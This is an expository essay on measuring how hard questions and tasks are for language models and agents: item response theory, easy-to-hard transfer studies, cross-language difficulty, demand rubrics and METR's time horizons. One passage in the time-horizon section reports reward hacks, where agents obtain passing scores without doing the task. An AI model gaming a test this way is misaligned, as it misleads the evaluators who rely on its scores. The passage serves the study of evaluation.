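| School grade | the level of schooling at which students can usually answer |
| Expert rating | an expert's judgement, from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard) |
| Cognitive skill | the kind of thinking required, in five levels from remembering to evaluating |
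| Question length | number of words |
| Answer length | number of characters |
| Reasoning steps | number of smaller problems whose answers the solver has to combine |
| Model loss | how improbable the correct answer is, on average, to models trained on increasing amounts of similar data |

The correlations between these gradings were fairly low, so a question that is hard by one grading may be easy by another.

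*Item response theory* (IRT), which testing organisations use for school and university entrance exams, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from who answered what correctly. When researchers apply it to language models, the models are the test-takers. In its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly depends only on the model's ability $\theta_j$ and the question's difficulty $\beta_i$:

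$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}} .$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 12% at difficulty 3.

We don't know the models' abilities beforehand, but they cancel out when we compare two questions. Among models that get exactly one of questions A and B right, the odds that the correct one is A are $e^{\beta_B-\beta_A}$. If 800 models got only A right and 200 got only B right, B is harder by $\ln(800/200)\approx 1.39$.

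When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions by difficulty in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong. It is most useful when different models answered different questions, because a question that only strong models attempted would look too easy if ranked by that share.

More elaborate versions add a *discrimination* value $a_i$, for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and a guessing rate $c_i$:

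$$P(\text{correct})=c_i+\frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)}} .$$

### A few easy examples

Hase and colleagues mainly tested Llama-2-70B, an open language model. They used four datasets, covering school science, high-school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They gave the model eight or ten solved questions in the prompt, fine-tuned it on 160 questions, or trained a simple classifier on its internal activity. In each case they compared easy training questions with hard ones, and tested the model only on hard questions. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training also provides:

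$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{accuracy after easy training}-\text{accuracy without training}}{\text{accuracy after hard training}-\text{accuracy without training}} .$$

Suppose a model gets 40% of college questions right without examples, 50% with college examples and 48% with high-school examples. The high-school examples then recover 80% of the gap between 40% and 50%.

In most of the tests, training on easy problems recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. For the two science datasets, easy and hard examples in the prompt worked equally well. Recovery fell somewhat when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions, examples from the eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from the third grade (ages 8 to 9) recovered 57%. In the invented example, this would mean a fall from 47.4% to 45.7%.

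Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones. If a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, the same budget buys twice as many easy questions, and training on these usually produced higher accuracy on hard questions. On college science, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong also produced higher accuracy than training on hard questions with 20% wrong, because the extra label errors did more harm than the gap in difficulty.

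Hase and colleagues suggest that a few examples lead the model to use knowledge it already has rather than teach it new skills. In a 2020 study, BERT, a much smaller language model, did worse on commonsense questions when its training questions were easy, perhaps because it had less knowledge to draw on. If the larger model is using existing knowledge, the college questions may not be far from its pretraining data, even though they are far from the third-grade examples in difficulty. That data probably includes a lot of college-level science, and Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that it includes the test questions.

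### Conflicting results

Other researchers reached different conclusions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises four more studies, led by Zhiqing Sun, Zhe Yang, Mucong Ding and Benjamin Pikus. The table is based on that summary.

| Study | Hard for whom | Training method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, 2024 | people and models | examples in the prompt, simple classifier, fine-tuning | Easy questions work almost as well as hard ones on a hard test |
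| Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, 2024 | people | reinforcement learning | Training only on easy tasks can work better than training on all tasks |
| Zhe Yang and colleagues, 2024 | people | fine-tuning, examples in the prompt | Hard questions make a model more consistent on similar questions than easy ones do |
| Mucong Ding and colleagues, 2024 | people and models | fine-tuning | Transfer is best at similar difficulty and weakens as the training questions get harder |
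| Benjamin Pikus and colleagues, 2025 | models | reinforcement learning | Training on the hardest questions works best |

Differences in training method may explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones. They also found that reward models trained on easy problems could judge solutions to harder ones, perhaps because judging a solution is easier than producing one.

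Pikus and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts. If every attempt at an easy problem succeeds, the model learns nothing from it. Training on hard problems may therefore have worked best because they gave the model more to learn from, regardless of the gap in difficulty between the training and test problems.

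The studies also defined "hard" differently. Ding and colleagues used item response theory (IRT), but they searched for a group of language models whose ranking of the questions by difficulty best matched human annotators' ranking. Pikus and colleagues considered only difficulty for models.

### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

Kordi and colleagues suspected that relying on human judgements of difficulty had caused some of the confusion. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that published thousands of language models' scores on the same tests. They fitted the Rasch model separately to six datasets, then sorted each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest.

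| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | competition mathematics, hardest level only | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 |

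They also tried versions of IRT with more parameters, but some of the estimates made no sense. One version placed questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the scale.

Kordi and colleagues' Rasch estimates hardly depended on which leaderboard models they used. Estimates from a random quarter of the models put the questions in almost the same order, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.998. But a random quarter contains about the same mix of models as the whole, so this doesn't show that the order holds for newer models. Two Qwen3 models whose answers weren't used in the estimates provide a better check, and both became less accurate as the groups of questions got harder.

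Difficulty for models was only weakly related to difficulty for people, with most Spearman correlations between IRT difficulty and human gradings falling between −0.3 and 0.3. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with IRT difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, where using only the hardest level may have weakened any relation. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models (−0.28).

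One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest group, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do was in the easiest group. Mistakes in the answer key could make an easy question look hard, but Kordi and colleagues found few when they checked samples from the hardest groups. In GSM8K they found five, less than 4% of the group.

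Hase and colleagues had found that Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell as questions got harder, under every human grading of difficulty. The two findings are compatible, because even a weak correlation can produce a clear trend in averages over many questions.

### Training on one level of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each difficulty group, tested it on the other nine groups, and subtracted the original model's accuracy from the copy's.

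The gains were largest in the groups next to the training group and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, whether the test questions were easier or harder than the training questions. When the gap was large, some fine-tuned copies did worse than the original model. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen2.5-14B did well on the neighbouring groups, but its performance dropped quickly in the harder half. After training on the hardest BBH questions, it did worse on easy ones than it had before training.

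The size of the effect depended on the dataset and the model. On ARC, training on any group made almost no difference to performance on the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models showed moderate transfer between groups, while the Llama models showed none for most groups.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer between levels of difficulty. They argue that many questions that people find hard are easy for models, so a test set labeled hard may have been closer to the easy training set than it seemed. They also compared ten levels instead of two or three, so they could test larger gaps.

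Different measurement methods could also explain part of the conflict. Suppose training on hard questions raises accuracy on a hard test by 2 points, and training on easy ones raises it by 1.5. Hase and colleagues' formula would give a recovery of 75%, while Kordi and colleagues' method would show almost no gain.

Even if computing difficulty from models' failures isn't circular, difficulty may not fully explain the pattern in the new results. BBH combines many kinds of task, and MMLU-Pro combines many subjects. If some tasks are mostly easy and others mostly hard, groups close in difficulty will share more tasks than groups far apart. A model trained on one group could then do best on neighbouring groups because their content is similar. Repeating the experiment within a single task would separate the two explanations.

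Small gains on the easiest questions are also hard to interpret, because a model that already gets nearly all of them right has little room to improve.

Results on MATH show that fine-tuning can make a model worse for reasons other than the difficulty of the training problems. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with the dataset, every model got worse. They therefore replaced those solutions, where they could, with correct ones generated by Qwen2.5 14B or Llama 3.1 8B. The harder groups of problems presumably kept more of the original solutions, since the two models would have solved fewer of those problems. Some of the weak transfer from hard to easy problems on MATH may therefore come from the style of the solutions.

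### The same question in another language

A question's difficulty for models also depends on its language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the Rasch model separately for each language to 102 models' answers to 250 arithmetic word problems in 11 languages. Grading by number of reasoning steps or by school grade would give a problem the same difficulty in every language, because translation changes neither.

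The Spearman correlation between two languages' difficulty rankings averaged only 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. The standard deviation of a problem's rank across the languages averaged 49 places, while unrelated rankings would give about 70. Some problems kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across most of the scale.

Difficulty was still more stable across languages than the other quantities in IRT. The average correlation between languages was only about 0.10 for discrimination. On translated exam questions, difficulty agreed somewhat better in science and medicine (0.59) than in other subjects (0.49), perhaps because facts and formulas change less in translation.

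Dhar and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to particular questions that become easier or harder in translation, after accounting for some languages being harder overall. A developer who used English results to choose easy training problems in Telugu would therefore often choose the wrong ones.

### Grading what a question demands

IRT can't rate a new question's difficulty until models have answered it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question by what it demands of whoever answers it. It uses 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need, and *atypicality*,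 which reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Atypicality comes closest of these to measuring distance from the training data. But GPT-4o assigns the level based on the question's text, without searching any model's training data.

GPT-4o graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 rubrics. To check its grades, five of the researchers graded a sample and discussed their disagreements. The average agreement between GPT-4o's levels and their final levels was 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

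In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose the levels so that roughly one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer a question at level $l$, which is one in 100 at level 3. They have not yet calibrated this rule of thumb on real test-takers.

They also estimate a model's ability on each rubric as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success when no other demand is higher. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question has levels of 2 and 1 on these rubrics. But it scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of advanced mathematics problems with levels of about 4 to 5.

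The same model scored 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems but more knowledge of natural and applied science. A single difficulty score would hide this difference and could not show which kind of training would help.

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, for each of 15 models to predict from the 19 numbers for each question whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared this method with a random forest that used word embeddings of the question, and with LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives average AUCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

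| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The rubric levels don't depend on the tested model's results, but the random forest is trained on that model's answers to the other benchmarks. It uses none of the model's answers to the new benchmark, so its forecasts there are real predictions.

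Its advantage over the other predictors was greatest on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did no better than guessing. This fits the earlier finding that chemistry and engineering questions can have similar text but different success rates. However, the embeddings were GloVe, an old type that represents each word separately, so a modern text embedding might do better.

For GPT-4o, the predictor using word embeddings had an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. This may be a side effect of the test. Leaving out an easy benchmark lowers the model's average accuracy on the remaining ones, so a predictor that had learned little more than that average would predict too many failures on the easy benchmark and too few on a hard one left out the same way.

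The rubrics' AUC of 0.75 may partly reflect differences in difficulty between benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of questions correctly on a benchmark of date calculations and 27.2% on one about chemistry. If the AUC combines questions from all the benchmarks, a predictor could do fairly well by rating the chemistry questions as harder, even if it couldn't predict which of them the model would get right.

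Predictions on new benchmarks were also less reliable for the strongest model. The AUC was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough for the best models. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scales would now need many more questions at level 5 and above.

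Differences in method may explain why the human-written rubrics succeeded even though Kordi and colleagues found only weak correlations between human gradings and difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues compared one grading at a time with difficulty within a single dataset, where the questions are fairly similar. The random forest combines 19 numbers across very different benchmarks and learns which demands matter for each model. One could test how much each difference contributes by calculating the random forest's AUC separately within each new benchmark.

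## Task length as a measure of how far an agent must generalise

One of Zhou and colleagues' rubrics rates how long a competent person would need to answer a question. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures difficulty only by human working time. It tests *agents*, language models that carry out a task through many actions, such as running commands and editing files.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

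### Human times and the fitted curve

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The table gives five of them.

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out from examples how to convert data between formats, and write the script | 56 minutes |
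| Make a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster | 8 hours |

To measure the length of a task, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

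Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}} .$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are therefore $(h/t)^{\beta}$. For an agent with $h=60$ minutes and $\beta=1$, the odds are 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task (80%) and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task (20%). The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

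$$h_{80}=\frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}} .$$

In the 2025 study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1.

The curve has the same form as the Rasch model, with $\ln h$ as the agent's ability and $\ln t$ as the task's difficulty. Difficulty is based on how long people take, rather than on models' mistakes, so it is fixed before a new model attempts the task. Time horizon therefore avoids the circularity of a difficulty scale computed from models' failures.

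### Horizons up to November 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives four of them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

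In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected these estimates. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* METR's findings that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can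 complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The main limit of the January suite was its shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The five measured times may also come from very few successes, because people failed in about half of their attempts (272 of 558) when the shortest tasks are excluded.

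Cheating adds another uncertainty. METR checks for *reward hacks*, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times, with two honest successes, two hacks and two failures. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts hacks as failures, 67% if it counts them as successes, and 50% if it discards them. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed in how they scored cheating.

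### Why length might measure distance

METR doesn't use any model's training data to calculate a task's length, so a long task isn't necessarily far from that data. The argument for expecting it to be far is that developers have a reason to train agents mostly on short tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and learns from the results, and attempts at long tasks cost more and give the agent less frequent feedback.

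A task that takes a person a week may depend on skills that short tasks rarely require, such as keeping a plan consistent over thousands of actions, or discovering on the fourth day that a decision made on the first was wrong. If so, length is a kind of distance from the training data, and the time horizon measures how far beyond its training tasks an agent can generalise. We can call this the *horizon-length hypothesis*.

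The argument has a gap, because the companies with the leading agents don't publish the lengths of their training tasks. An agent with a horizon of one week may have trained on many week-long projects, so that another one is quite familiar to it. Or it may rarely have trained on anything longer than an hour, in which case a project of 40 working hours is at least 40 times as long as most of its training tasks. A rise in the horizon from one model to the next is just as ambiguous, since the developer may have improved the agent's ability to generalise or trained it on longer tasks.

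METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for a single step. More actions give an agent more chances to make a mistake, even if every action is familiar, so this reason for using task length does not depend on distance from the training data.

### The constant-hazard model

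The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. If an agent fails at each step with probability $q$, it completes $n$ steps with probability $(1-q)^n$. With $q=1\%$, the agent has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69.

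In continuous time, the chance of success halves each time the task grows by the length $h$:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h} .$$

To find the 80% horizon, set this to 0.8 and solve for $t$:

$$h_{80}=h\cdot\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32\,h .$$

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent.

This model can explain why success falls on longer tasks and why horizons grow, without assuming that agents generalise to unfamiliar lengths. Halving the chance of failure per step from 1% to 0.5% raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. An agent could therefore double its horizon just by making fewer mistakes on the kinds of step it has already practised.

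The predicted ratio doesn't match METR's results well. The figures below are from the original suite. The GPT-5 figures appear in a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |

The model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was about a tenth. This comparison is weak evidence against the model, because the confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to over 21 hours, and at the lower limit the model would predict an 80% horizon of about 37 minutes. METR also calculated both horizons before it corrected the curve fitting. But Kwa and colleagues also report a larger gap than the model predicts,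 with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

OpenAI's measurements of its own research work allow another check of the constant-hazard model. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, since the agent has to get through the same risk twice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The model predicts 21% ($0.46^2$) for tasks of four to eight hours, but the estimate is 35%. In March, the estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where the model predicts 5%.

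Differences between tasks can explain why an agent's success rate falls more slowly than it would if the hazard were constant across all tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Across all tasks, its success rate is 50% at about 97 minutes and 80% at about 20 minutes. The 80% horizon is then about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's data, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

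METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks of similar length differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same hazard, the chance of success would be 63% at 90 minutes and 40% at three hours. With six attempts per task, METR's current practice, an agent would succeed every time on at most 7% of the tasks and fail every time on at most 5%.

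The assumption that one failure ruins a task is also doubtful, because agents can notice and correct mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating actions that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. The two samples aren't directly comparable, since o1's failures were on harder tasks, but they suggest that some of the growth in horizons comes from better recovery. o1 most often failed by giving up too early (16 of 32 runs), and a constant risk of error per minute is a poor description of that kind of failure.

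If the horizon-length hypothesis is right, the hazard should rise once a task becomes longer than those in training, so success should fall faster than under a constant hazard. In METR's and OpenAI's figures it falls more slowly, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the fall look slower and could hide a rising hazard within each task. A better test would be to track an agent's failure rate over the course of similar tasks and check whether it rises after the longest length used in training.

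### Training agents with more steps

Researchers who train smaller agents publish how many steps they allow. Their results support the premise that long training is difficult, but provide little evidence of how far agents generalise from short tasks to long ones.

*Long-MDR* (2026) trained an agent to answer research questions by searching for evidence, with a limit on its rounds of tool use. With a limit of 75 rounds from the start, the agent at first scored about as well on held-out questions as it did with a limit of 25. Its scores then declined with further training, even though its training loss kept falling. The researchers explain that an agent that can't yet search reliably wastes the extra rounds on attempts that are already failing. They therefore started with a low limit and raised it to 75 as the agent improved.

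*Elastic Horizon* (2026) used GRPO to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found that the effect of a high limit on interactions depends on the tasks. A limit of 50 helped on AppWorld, where tasks require several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. Adjusting the limit during training gave the best results on both.

These experiments changed the limit on an agent's steps but kept the tasks the same. An agent that fails after training with a limit of 75 may do so because it learned poorly from long, unsuccessful attempts, not because the length is unfamiliar. The agent in *Long-MDR* was allowed 75 rounds by the end of training, so its success at that limit isn't generalisation to a new length.

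To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the rules and the individual decisions the same and change only the number of steps a solution requires. Researchers could then train one agent on short versions, another on long versions and a third on a mixture, and test all three on long versions. If the first agent makes more mistakes per step on the long versions than on the short ones, even at the same kinds of step, length itself is a source of difficulty. If its error rate per step stays the same, the constant-hazard model is enough.

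Zhao and colleagues trained small models on letter puzzles that all had the same number of steps, and the models failed on puzzles with a different number. But a commercial agent presumably trains on tasks of many lengths. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), which surveys 1,547 papers related to long tasks, still treats it as an open question whether agents' reliability on such tasks improves with scale.

### Tasks that differ in more than length

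The essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* objects that length is a poor guide to difficulty. Kwa and colleagues did find that length explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates, but their tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. A relation that is strong over such a wide range can still be weak among tasks that take between one and two hours.

The content of the tasks also changes with length. In the original suite, tasks under a minute were single steps, such as choosing a file from a list, while most longer ones required the agent to carry out a project using tools. Success rates dropped abruptly at the boundary between the two groups. Some of the overall relation between length and success may therefore come from the difference between single steps and projects.

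METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models, using item response theory to estimate difficulty and a flexible curve in place of the line. The curve was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

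A task's length can also vary greatly depending on who does it. On a set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An issue that took a maintainer ten minutes might count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours if contractors were timed instead.

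Task length has some connection with unfamiliarity. Contractors need more time partly because they have to learn how the code works, and an agent that has never seen the code has to do the same. Human time may therefore reflect how much someone with general training must learn during the task. But the agent's training data may cover the subject much better or much worse than that person's experience does.

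Horizons also vary between domains. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different absolute horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This 54-point range is much larger than the 11-point gap between tasks of two to four hours and tasks of four to eight hours, although the three types of task may also differ in length.

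At equal length, agents do worse on "messier" tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for messiness on 16 factors, including whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes during the task. METR later found that agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Newsroom America reports that in the November 2026 update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

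METR can reply by pointing to the growth over time. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and the cleaner tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier ones had levelled off. If messiness lowers every model's horizon by the same factor, a horizon measured on clean tasks overstates practical ability, but the doubling time is still right. This reply is less convincing for work that needs good judgement, where progress may be slower because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer.

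### Forecasting the next model

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Such an extrapolation assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate, which could be true even if task length didn't measure distance from the training data or predict success on a particular task very well.

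Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes a person half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is halved too, but the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

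An error that depends on a task's length could still distort the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Estimates of the time horizon also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

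While the best models' horizons were in Fithian's flat region, between 3 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could have produced several doublings. The trend did not slow once horizons passed 30 minutes, although a slowdown would be expected if ability kept rising at the same rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months.

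We can now check the forecast from 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, and a doubling time of 207 days since 2019. GPT-6 Astra came out about 500 days after o3, so the long-run trend predicts a horizon of about 10 hours. The faster trend that Kwa and colleagues found among models from 2024, with a doubling time of 143 days, predicts about 21 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the first prediction was too low by a factor of four and the second by a factor of two.

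The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks, but both forecasts were real predictions, and both were much closer than assuming no further progress. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend and suggested that growth might have sped up. They also extrapolated when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029. A 40-hour horizon is only about two doublings short of that length, or a little over seven months at the rate in Faisal's article.

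### Forecasting a single task

A time horizon is much less useful for predicting whether an agent will complete a particular task. For GPT-5, the curve implied by its two original horizons gives a 58% chance of success at 90 minutes and 44% at three hours, but GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks in this range. The curve gets the average roughly right, but it gives every task of the same length the same forecast, so it can't separate the tasks GPT-5 always completed from those it always failed.

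Results from other models may help more. Kwa and colleagues compared which tasks different models complete and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Part of this correlation arises because all models do worse on longer tasks. But they also observe that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, and that sampling easier or harder tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. An earlier model's failure on a two-hour task is therefore useful evidence about how the next model will do on that task, but such evidence isn't available for a task that no model has attempted.

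Length should be more informative when a task is far shorter than the horizon. If an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and $\beta=0.8$, the curve gives it a 98% chance of completing a 16-minute task. Agents appear to be much less reliable on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for tasks inside Google. By his comparison, the horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure would be lower without his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible instructions and faulty tools.

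Much of this gap may come from whose time is measured. If the companies' figures refer to experienced staff who know the code, then a task that takes them 16 minutes might take an outside contractor 80 to 290 minutes, based on METR's factor of 5 to 18. For tasks of that length, the same curve predicts a success rate of 94% to 84%, much closer to 80%. The messiness of real tasks could account for the rest. An engineer who applies METR's curve to a task in a familiar codebase should therefore first estimate how long the task would take a skilled newcomer.

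## Defining distance by where models fail

If an input is called "far" because a model failed on it, then "models fail far from their training data" is true by definition and cannot be used to predict errors. Predictions based on task length or nearest-neighbour distance can turn out to be wrong, because those measures do not depend on whether the model fails.

Ten invented questions show the problem. The distances come from the training data alone, and models A and B have each answered every question.

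| Question | Distance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.2 | right | right |
| 3 | 0.3 | right | right |
| 4 | 0.4 | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | 0.5 | right | right |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | wrong |
| 7 | 0.7 | wrong | right |
| 8 | 0.8 | right | right |
| 9 | 0.9 | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | 1.0 | wrong | wrong |

We can now define "far" in three ways and compare model A's accuracy on far and near questions.

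| A question is far if | A's accuracy on far questions | A's accuracy on near questions |
|---|---|---|
| A got it wrong | 0% | 100% |
| B got it wrong | 25% | 83% |
| its distance is above 0.5 | 40% | 80% |

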